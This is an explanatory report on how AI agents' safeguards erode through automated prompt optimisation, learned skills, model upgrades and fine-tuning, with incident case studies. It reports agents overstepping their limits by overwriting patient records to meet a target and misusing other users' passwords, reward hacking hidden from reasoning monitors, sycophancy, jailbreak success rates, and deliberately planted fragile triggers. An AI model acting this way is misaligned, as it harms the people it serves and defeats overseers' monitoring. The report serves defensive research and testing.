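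1. A model proposes an edit to the current harness, such as a shorter set of instructions.
2. The system runs the old and the new harness on the same batch of tasks.
3. An acceptance gate, the rule for keeping or rejecting a change, compares the results. The simplest gate keeps the new harness if it completes more tasks.
4. Whichever harness the gate keeps becomes the starting point for the next edit.

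When an optimiser edits a system automatically, nobody has to read the edits, and anything that does not affect the score may be removed. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting agent that removed the logging its own hallucination detector relied on.

### How one rule hides the loss of another

Suppose the shop instructs its agent to follow the approval rule for refunds above 200 dollars, and also to send every claim above 200 dollars to the fraud team and wait for an answer. The shop tests each combination of these two rules on simulated fraudsters and accepts a failure rate of up to 5 percent.

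| Rules in place | Fraudulent claims paid | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0% | 2 |
| Only the approval rule | 1% | 1 |
| Only the fraud-team rule | 2% | 1 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 |

The margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would let harm exceed the set limit. In symbols:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > τ }

Here T is the set of safeguards in place, T′ is the set that remains after some deletions, h is the harm rate and τ is the limit. When the shop has both rules, fraud would exceed 5 percent only if both were deleted, so the margin is two.

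Now the optimiser proposes deleting the fraud-team rule. Without it, honest customers no longer wait, so the agent resolves more complaints, while the share of fraudulent claims it pays rises only from 0 to 1 percent. If the batch contains four fraudulent claims, there is a 4 percent chance that the agent pays any of them. Because the remaining rule hides the deletion's effect, So and colleagues call such a deletion masked. The margin has fallen from two to one, and the next deletion would let 60 percent of the fraud through.

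Human maintainers mostly leave overlapping rules alone, but a gate that compares task scores favours deleting whichever rule slows the agent down.

### Four safeguards in 16 combinations

So and colleagues tested this in two simulated settings. In AppWorld, an existing benchmark, an assistant uses apps such as Gmail and Venmo for one user and has notes containing login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working password. In OpsSim, an agent clears old entries from a cache, and its notes include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Each setting had four written safeguards, and the researchers measured harm under all 16 combinations.

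The table shows how often an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash misused a password in AppWorld when it had only one safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it does | Misuse with this safeguard alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner label | Names the owner of every note | 0% |
| Password match | Allows a noted password only if it matches the user's own | 0.8% |
| Account check | Has the agent confirm after login whose account it is in | 41.7% |
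| General warning | Forbids acting on another person's account | 16.7% |

The agent misused passwords in 69.2 percent of runs without any safeguards and in none with all four. Either the owner label or the password match is enough on its own to keep misuse within the study's limit of 5 percent. Deleting both raises misuse to 5.8 percent, so the full set has a margin of two, meaning that at least two safeguards must be deleted to exceed the limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the margin would have been three. The account check is also more effective than the results suggest, because the audit counted opening another person's profile as misuse even when the agent was following the check.

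The researchers then ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gates, usually for eight rounds with 40 tasks per batch, about four of which were traps. In 393 of the loops, they planted the edits. In each round they proposed deleting one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random, and the gate accepted or rejected the deletion. These loops show how gates respond to deletions, but not how often a real optimiser would propose one. In the other 18 loops, a model rewrote the text freely.

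### Drift and selection

A gate can demand more than a higher score. A significance gate keeps an edit only if the improvement is too large to put down to chance, with at most a 5 percent risk of accepting an edit that does nothing. So and colleagues approximate the chance that an edit passes each kind of gate as follows:

z = mean gain × √(batch size) ÷ standard deviation

simple gate: Φ(z)

significance gate: Φ(z − 1.645)

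The gain on a task is the new harness's result minus the old one's, and the standard deviation measures how much the gain varies between tasks. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and 1.645 is the critical value for a 5 percent risk.

When z is near zero, chance determines whether an edit is accepted. The researchers call this drift, a term from population genetics. The simple gate then accepts a useless or harmful edit up to half the time, while the significance gate accepts it about 5 percent of the time. For deletions in AppWorld, z was close to zero, and the simple gate accepted 48 percent of them while the significance gate accepted 4 percent. Five of the six loops with the simple gate ended above the harm limit, four of them with no safeguards left. None of the six loops with the significance gate ended above the limit. The deletions did not improve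 performance either, since the simple gate's final harnesses solved 35.8 percent of new ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0 percent for the original.

The significance gate slows drift but doesn't stop it, because each round carries another chance of error. The researchers project a 19 percent chance that a loop in AppWorld would lose its protection within 64 rounds, and a 77 percent chance within 200. The gate also rejects most of the useful edits. It accepted an edit that raised success by 7.5 points only 8 percent of the time, while the simple gate accepted it 96 percent of the time.

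Selection occurs when a deletion really improves the score. Suppose that in every hundred complaints, deleting the fraud-team rule lets the agent resolve seven it used to fail and makes it fail two it used to resolve. The mean gain per complaint is 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

| Tasks in the batch | z | Simple gate accepts | Significance gate accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
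| 40 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 120 | 1.83 | 0.97 | 0.57 |

Tripling the batch from 40 to 120 tasks doubles the chance that the significance gate deletes the rule. The larger batch measures the rule's cost more precisely, and the cost is real. It does much less to measure the rule's benefit, which the other rule hides. In AppWorld, masked deletions caused new harm in about 1.6 percent of trap tasks, so a batch with four traps would reveal some harm about 6 percent of the time and a batch with twelve about 18 percent. Even then, a gate that scores only task success would ignore it. (The approximation is rough for small batches, where the exact test that the researchers used is stricter.)

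Experiments in OpsSim confirmed the effect of batch size. Under one safeguard there, the agent must ask an entry's owner before deleting it. The researchers made this rule reduce task success by having some owners never reply. When the rule lowered task success by 15 points, all six loops with 40-task batches lost their protection, but none of the six with 20-task batches did. When it lowered task success by 3 points, no loop with 40-task batches lost protection, but five of six with 120-task batches did. The evidence for the largest batches is weaker because they drew repeatedly on the same 60 tasks. If each task had been counted once, the gate would have rejected four of the ten deletions it accepted.

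Some of these deletions might be sensible. When OpsSim limited the agent to three steps per task, the four safeguards together cut DeepSeek's success from 100 to 30 percent, and few companies would accept that loss to keep all four. But a company that knowingly deletes a safeguard can check what else prevents the same harm, while the gate measures only the gain in task success.

The researchers recorded their predictions before each round of experiments. The predictions held in 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims. Three results were smaller than predicted but in the predicted direction, two were larger, and in two tests a gate that checked for harm protected less than expected. The direction of these results is therefore more trustworthy than their size. The researchers developed the drift account only after the selection effect they had predicted did not appear in AppWorld.

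### What a check for harm misses

A natural improvement is to have the gate check for harm as well as success. The table compares five gates in AppWorld, with six loops each. The original harness had a margin of two.

| What an edit must achieve | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
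| More tasks solved, no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| More tasks solved, no new harm in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| More tasks solved, still safe without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| A statistically significant gain | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

In the 120 extra runs, every loop stayed within the harm limit, but five of the six ended with a margin of only one. A check for harm should behave this way when safeguards overlap, because a masked deletion leaves the system safe but without protection against a further failure.

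The researchers then simulated one such failure by running the final harnesses with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. In one loop, the gate had checked every trap task in its batches and accepted three deletions without detecting new harm, leaving the password match as the only safeguard. With that harness, DeepSeek misused passwords in 2.5 percent of runs and Qwen3-30B in 57.5 percent. The owner label and the password match were interchangeable for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the label. Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the label and at least one other safeguard, compared with 89 of 200 runs with harnesses that lacked the label.

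The 57.5 percent figure shows how badly a system can fail after losing its margin, but it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary model change. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 percent of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few companies would choose it for this work. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can do the tasks, the same harness misused passwords in at most 5 percent of runs.

A strong model may also avoid the harm without a rule against it. The researchers deleted the rules on verifying identity and asking for confirmation from τ²-bench, a benchmark that includes a retail support agent. DeepSeek's violation rate changed by at most 5 points, and without the confirmation rule the agent still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes it made. If the shop's model behaved like this, deleting its approval rule would do no harm until the shop switched to a model that behaved differently.

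### Edits that leave the rules standing

When a model was free to write its own edits, it rarely deleted a safeguard and more often added a condition to it. One rewrite told the agent to check whose account it was in only if it was unsure who owned the note, so the agent skipped the check when it was confident but wrong. With the rewritten check as the only safeguard, misuse occurred in 63 percent of runs, compared with 38 percent for the original. Of the ten edits to safety text that gates accepted in these loops, seven relaxed a check. On average, the ten edits raised success on new tasks by 7.5 points, so the gates were selecting for a real improvement.

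So and colleagues also ran the published prompt optimiser GEPA three times, unmodified. All three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word, but two of them changed the template for login notes from a record into an instruction to log in with the stored details. Neither of these two caused harm under DeepSeek. Under Qwen3-30B, one led to misuse in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, compared with none of 80 for the original harness. These are few events from three optimiser runs, but they show that counting the surviving rules is not enough to establish that a harness is still safe.

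Failure to record why rules exist explains little of this kind of decay, because a gate that compares scores would let the optimiser delete a fully documented rule as readily as an unexplained one. Written reasons could still help the people who set up the loop see which rules prevent the same harm and which text the optimiser should not touch.

### Freezing the text or removing one safeguard at a time

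The researchers tested two remedies. The less demanding one makes the safety text read-only by having the system restore it after every edit. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, this preserved all the safety text, and the final harnesses solved 72.5 percent of ordinary tasks, more than with any other gate. They caused no harm with DeepSeek and misused passwords in 1.9 percent of runs with Qwen3-30B.

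Freezing protects the words of a rule, but an optimiser can add other words that work against it. In one of the four harnesses, it added a tip telling the agent not to use steps on extra account checks. Someone also has to know which text to freeze. In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops within the harm limit and lowered task success by 5 points. But the researchers already knew from testing all 16 combinations that this rule was enough on its own. A frozen rule also stays in place after it is no longer needed, unless a person removes it.

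The other remedy is to test directly for lost margin by removing each safeguard from the new harness in turn, and to accept the harness only if every reduced version stays within the harm limit. None of the six AppWorld loops with this gate lost protection, and it preserved more safeguards than the gate with 120 extra runs in all six matched comparisons, for a similar amount of testing. It needed 30 trap runs for each safeguard, about 1,200 over the six loops. But with 30 runs, a reduced version with a true harm rate of 10 percent would still pass about 18 percent of the time.

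The gate substantially reduced task success when the safeguards themselves did. In three-step OpsSim, it kept three of the four safeguards, but task success was 35 points lower than with the simple gate. The gate also does not detect changes of wording, so the optimiser was able to weaken the password match in all three loops with free rewriting.

The shop could use both remedies. It could keep the refund limit in the refund tool's code, where the optimiser can't change it, and still let the optimiser rewrite the advice on tone and delivery times. It could then run its 300 simulated conversations twice in a test environment, once without the written rule and once without the check in the code. If the agent overpays in either run, the shop has only one working safeguard against fraud.

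### Unsafe lessons in memory and skills

An agent can also become less safe by adding text, such as the lessons many agents save from finished tasks as notes or skills. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent that learns from its history that refunds earn good ratings and starts offering refunds nobody has asked for. The paper also reports that a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent after it had saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming.

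A longer prompt might cause such a drop whatever its content. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the saved lessons with extra instructions of the same length. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of harmful browser requests with no saved lessons, 51 percent with lessons from harmless tasks, and 38 percent with the extra instructions. The content of the lessons therefore caused the increase. Harmful compliance rose in all seven models tested, mostly because the lessons described how to get things done and not when to stop. Saving examples of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

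Harmless experience seems to make agents more willing to follow harmful requests, but it rarely makes them cause harm when the request is harmless. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. After a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, every combination had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of this harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. Checking one agent's skills both when it wrote them and when it reused them cut harm from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but also reduced the share of harmless tasks it completed from 53 to 41 percent. When each repaired skill was also tested on harmless tasks before being kept, the agent completed 52 percent of harmless tasks, with harm at 5.3 percent.

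*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that had learned from ordinary feedback failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while matching agents that had not learned failed none. But the researchers had searched for tests that would separate the two groups. Across all the candidate tests, the failure rates were 32 percent for agents that had learned and 24 percent for those that had not. One agent rewrote a tool that had hidden sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request.

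Checking each change separately can miss harm that arises from a combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one update that adds an employee called Bob to the group allowed to use the bank accounts, and another that adds a new account. Either is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account. The researchers found 43 pairs of updates that were unsafe only when combined, and 18 sets of three that were unsafe even though every smaller combination was safe. A gate would catch such a combination only if its batch contained a task that used all the changed parts.

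*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter gate for saved lessons. The agent first states when the lesson applies, then tries it on similar tasks, on tasks that only look similar, and on tasks the agent could already solve. For the lesson "customers are happier after a refund", a complaint about an unbroken laptop would be a task that only looks similar. If the lesson fails only on tasks of that kind, the agent can narrow it and try again. Even with this gate, 3.6 percent of the lessons the agents kept were harmful.

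Removing a bad lesson later is harder, because the agent may already have built other notes and skills on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair those notes and skills, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning. If the shop deletes the note about refunds, the agent could still overpay, because last month it turned the note into a skill for calming angry customers.

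## What happens when the model or its surrounding software is replaced

The shop can freeze the refund rule so that no optimiser rewrites it, but the rule can still fail when the provider retires the model. An instruction's effect depends on the model that reads it, and the shop's 300 simulated conversations tested only one model. A successor with different training might follow the limit more strictly, or make an exception for a customer who mentions a sick child. In So and colleagues' experiments, a harness that was nearly harmless with one model failed in more than half of the runs with a weaker one.

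The check in the refund tool's code doesn't depend on the model in this way, but a more capable successor may find a route around it the old model never tried, such as the vouchers.

### Misconduct in nine model families

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested how models behave when nobody asks them to do anything wrong. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios that give an agent a performance target it may not be able to reach honestly. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. Its instructions allow only patients who meet the medical criteria, but the user wants at least 50 invitations a day. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify, and the agent can edit the records. One model, Minimax-M2.7, decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' lab results were probably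 typing errors and overwrote them all.

Each scenario has one version in which the user demands that the target be reached and another in which the user only mentions that reaching it would be good. Four models from different companies scored every run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as misconduct. The researchers ran models from 2025 and their successors through the same scenarios with the same harness, so only the model changed.

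| Family | Versions | Misconduct, old (%) | Misconduct, new (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0 | 62.8 | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3 | 21.2 | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2 | 43.8 | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4 | 25.0 | −5.4 |
| Minimax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5 | 35.9 | −6.6 |
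| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4 | 28.8 | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6 | 43.8 | −11.8 |

Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. With about 80 runs per model, only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to attribute to chance. The average change across the nine families is about one point, so a company that looked only at the average would miss that upgrading from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 more than tripled misconduct in these scenarios.

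When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to judge its own runs, it called 14 of its 17 cases of misconduct unethical, so ignorance does not explain most of the misconduct. The refund limit could fail in the same way if the shop's instructions also set a target, such as settling every complaint in one conversation.

The shop can't use the table to predict how a new model will handle refunds, because the rates depend heavily on the situation. Two of the scenarios involve nearly the same statistical checks. Across the 12 newer models in the study, misconduct occurred in 66.7 percent of runs when the agent was preparing a journal submission and 4.5 percent when it was preparing a grant renewal. The scenarios are also artificial, and no person checked the scores.

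### Attacks on successive models

Other comparisons measure attack success, the share of hostile prompts that get a harmful answer. A model can improve on this measure while its unprompted behaviour gets worse, or the reverse.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each generation, a separate automated search started from 400 harmful requests, disguised them with methods such as role play or simple codes, and kept the variants that worked best. Attack success was 21.3 percent for Gemma 1, 19.0 for Gemma 2, 33.7 for Gemma 3 and 12.3 for Gemma 4. Mitra repeated the search three times per model. Every result for Gemma 3 was higher than every result for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three repetitions are too few to establish statistical significance. The cause of the rise is also unclear, because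 the models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters across the generations and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images.

Attacks that the program had developed against one generation seldom worked on another. When Mitra replayed attacks from other generations on Gemma 3, they succeeded 4.5 to 6.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for attacks developed against Gemma 3 itself. A team that reran the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer, when it was probably more vulnerable. The kinds of request that worked also changed. Success with misinformation requests rose from 17 to 80 percent between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and success with cybercrime requests fell from 83 to 2 percent between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

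(These figures depend on a small model's judgement of what counts as harmful. In a sample, a larger model agreed with 74 percent of its harmful verdicts.)

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports a test in which professional testers wrote 726 hostile prompts, half of them with images, and people rated how harmful the models' answers were. Attack success rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5, and fell from Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may account for part of the rise. The Claude models were still the safest tested in both generations. A customer who is upgrading therefore needs to know how the new version compares with the old one, even if the family is safer than its competitors.

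### Fine-tuning for harmless work

A company can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the company's own work. The shop might fine-tune its model on last year's complaints so that it writes more like the shop's employees.

In 2023, several groups found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues showed that ten harmful examples could be enough, and that even harmless data could weaken refusals somewhat. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The training rewards the model only for the new task, so nothing keeps it from losing its tendency to refuse.

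Alssum and colleagues first trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, and then fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. Attacks succeeded 66.0 percent of the time after fine-tuning on maths problems, 46.4 percent after writing code and 6.2 percent after classifying film reviews. The 66 percent figure may overstate the danger for a commercial model, which has usually had much more safety training.

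The most reliable remedies mix some old safety examples into the new training data. The one that Alssum and colleagues recommend also stores the model's original outputs on those examples and penalises departures from them:

training loss = loss on the new task + λ × (current output − stored output)²

The factor λ sets how much weight the old behaviour gets. With 250 safety examples among 5,000 maths problems, attack success fell from 66.0 to 0.5 percent, and the model's maths score fell from 24.8 to 22.0 percent. A model trained this way can also become overcautious. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, the remedy raised refusals of harmless requests that looked dangerous from 1.3 to 14.4 percent.

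In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that most weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which their makers had already trained for safety, on 3,000 examples each from a harmless dataset. The table shows attack success for three ways of choosing the examples. An example's gradient measures how strongly it pushes the model's weights to change.

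| Examples used | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, which these models would normally answer at length. The damage therefore seems to come partly from a mismatch in style. Training on complaints to which employees replied only "Refund approved" might have the same effect, even though every refund was legitimate. Leaving out such examples requires no safety data, but it only reduces the damage and does not prevent it.

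### What a test before an update can establish

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's answers before an update can guarantee its behaviour afterwards, even if the shop fine-tunes the model only slightly.

Their argument starts from a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input x and an output y. One pair might be a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that provides them. A model f with weights θ is aligned, in their sense, if

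f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

One step of training on some data V changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here L is the loss, or how badly the model does on V, ∇L is its gradient, and α is the size of the step. The model is robust to V if, for any α, it also avoids every forbidden pair after the step. The theorem shows that, for almost any choice of O and V, an aligned model need not be robust, and a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell a robust model from a fragile one, even with unlimited questions.

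Models with different weights can compute the same function and still change differently when trained. For example, if a model multiplies its input by the product of its two weights, weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1. If a training step then reduces each weight by 0.01 times the other, the weights of 1 and 1 both become 0.99, and that model multiplies its input by about 0.98. In the other model, the weight of 10 barely changes but the weight of 0.1 falls to zero, so the model outputs zero for every input.

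Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They replace two neighbouring layers W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, which leaves every answer unchanged, and choose A so that one training step makes the network give a forbidden answer. A larger network allows more freedom in choosing A, so they can hide more forbidden answers in it.

The theorem proves that such models can exist, but the researchers don't claim that ordinary training produces them. They deliberately created fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B by rewarding refusals before a simulated update and harmful answers after it. The fragile Llama gave safe answers to 95 percent of a standard set of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, it gave safe answers to 9 percent, while the normal version stayed at 97 percent. When the step used maths problems instead of general instructions, the fragile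 Llama still answered safely 92 percent of the time. With the smallest step size, the researchers could not build a working trigger.

A hidden trigger is therefore a concern mainly when the model's supplier has a motive to plant one. The theorem also doesn't prevent retesting the model after the update, and the results on ordinary fine-tuning are already a reason to do so.

Someone with access to a model's weights can restrict updates so that they preserve a chosen property. The method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of weights within which the property holds, and moves the weights back inside if an update would take them out. The researchers tested it on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and detecting hate speech, where the property was accuracy on an earlier task. They estimate that accuracy from a sample,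 so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. A rule such as "The agent pays no customer more than 200 dollars per order, by any route" is much harder to express in this form, and a shop that rents its model usually can't see the weights.

### Thirty-five releases of one coding agent

Users who notice an agent getting worse after an update tend to blame the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the harness, the software around the model, matters. The study kept the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, on the same 50 programming tasks, twice per release.

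The share of solved tasks varied between 23 and 39 percent across releases, with no clear trend, and one of the earliest releases had the best score. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

The researchers argue that the two runs agree closely enough to rule out chance as the cause of the ups and downs. But the runs disagreed on 12.3 percent of tasks, which implies a margin of error of about five points either way for each release. Many of the smaller movements are probably noise, although a 16-point range is wider than chance alone would usually produce.

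The project's automatic tests did not catch the rising token use. One release, published a day after its predecessor, solved the same share of tasks, 26 percent, but used 52 percent more tokens. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the agent presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed every test because the tests checked whether the software ran correctly, not how the model behaved with it.

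Drops in quality most often accompanied changes to the part that communicates with the model and the part that manages its context, including compaction. Changes to the security components appeared harmless, but the study measured only solved tasks and cost. If a release had begun deleting files without asking for confirmation, these figures might not have shown it.

### How Claude Code's problems got past Anthropic's tests

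Three changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. They did not affect its safety, but Anthropic explained how each one got past the company's checks.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking to prevent long delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse work, but it considered this acceptable in exchange for faster answers. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. The tests had worked in this case, but the company had misjudged what its users wanted.

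A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning. Engineers had meant the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared reasoning at every turn after that, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Human and automatic reviewers and several layers of tests missed the bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

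On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had become more inclined to edit code without researching it first. Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to the instructions, have more of its staff use the public version, and release risky changes gradually.

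Programmers complain when a coding agent gets worse, but the shop cannot count on its customers to report errors. A customer who receives 600 dollars too much has no reason to say so.

### The return of Grok's old instructions

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions. One of them told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

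xAI noticed the posts the next morning. The update had been live for 16 hours by the time the company temporarily disabled the chatbot. It then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions.

If this account is right, xAI had stopped using the instructions but left the code that could insert them. Testing the approved instructions would not have revealed the problem, because the model was also receiving other text. To find it, the company would have had to check the complete text the model received after the update.

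Another possible explanation is that, according to PolitiFact, xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Those edits were deliberate, and the posts are consistent with them. The public evidence doesn't show how much each change contributed.

*xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* recounts that Grok had also misbehaved after changes to its instructions in February and May 2025. xAI blamed an employee in February and an unauthorised modification in May. After the May incident, it said it would start publishing Grok's instructions. Publishing them would help outsiders spot changes to the main text, but not necessarily text that other code adds while the system is running.

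### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

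OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as people tend to like models that agree with them. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the model.

Two days of monitoring and user complaints made the problem clear. Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added checks for sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour, even when the evidence is hard to quantify.

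This failure happened even though OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company lacked a test that could stop the release.

### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which were ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Companies often monitor this kind of reasoning for signs of shortcuts, so they want the model to write it freely.

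The penalty appears to have taught the model to mention shortcuts less often without making it take fewer of them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

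Google measured the effect by analysing the run afterwards. Anyone watching only the reasoning during training would have seen an apparent improvement. Checking which text the penalty was based on would have revealed the mistake directly. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

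If a model trained like this replaced the one in the refund agent, the shop's monitoring could fail even though nobody had changed it. A program that checks the agent's reasoning for signs of fraud or rule-breaking would raise fewer alarms, and the shop might conclude from this that the new model was safer.

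## Regression tests for systems whose behaviour varies

OpenAI released its sycophantic model because no release test measured sycophancy, and no test stopped OpenSSH's developers from dropping a fourteen-year-old safeguard. Developers of ordinary software usually guard against such failures with regression tests, which check that something that used to work still works. They typically write one while fixing a bug.

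1. The developer writes a short test that reproduces the bug and confirms that it fails on the faulty code.
2. The developer changes the code until the test passes.
3. The test joins the project's suite, which runs automatically after every change and blocks the release if any test fails.

A regression test protects a fix even when the person changing the system has never heard of the bug, while a written explanation of the fix helps only people who read it.

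Large test suites take too long to run after every small change, so many teams run only some of the tests. One method is to record which lines of code each test executes and run only the tests that touch the changed lines. This can miss a test that depends on the change in another way, such as through a settings file, so teams often still run the whole suite overnight or before a release. Selecting tests is harder for an agent, because one new sentence in its instructions could affect any conversation.

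### Tests for attacks

Security regression testing means keeping and rerunning tests for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Unlike most ordinary tests, a security test checks that something does not happen, even when somebody is trying to make it happen, so it needs variations on the original attack. If the shop tested only a single request for 900 dollars, it would not notice that five requests for 190 dollars each still work. The suite also needs requests from honest customers, since an agent that refused every refund would pass every fraud test.

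A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If a trick works in 1 percent of conversations, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 percent of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concerned security. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes treating instability under change as a separate risk, because a product's behaviour can shift when the provider updates the model or someone edits the documents the product searches, even if the product's code stays the same. The framework calls for separate sets of tests for policy violations, privacy leaks and hostile prompts. It is a proposal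 based on earlier research and on experience with one assistant for clinical-research software.

### Measuring a rate instead of a single result

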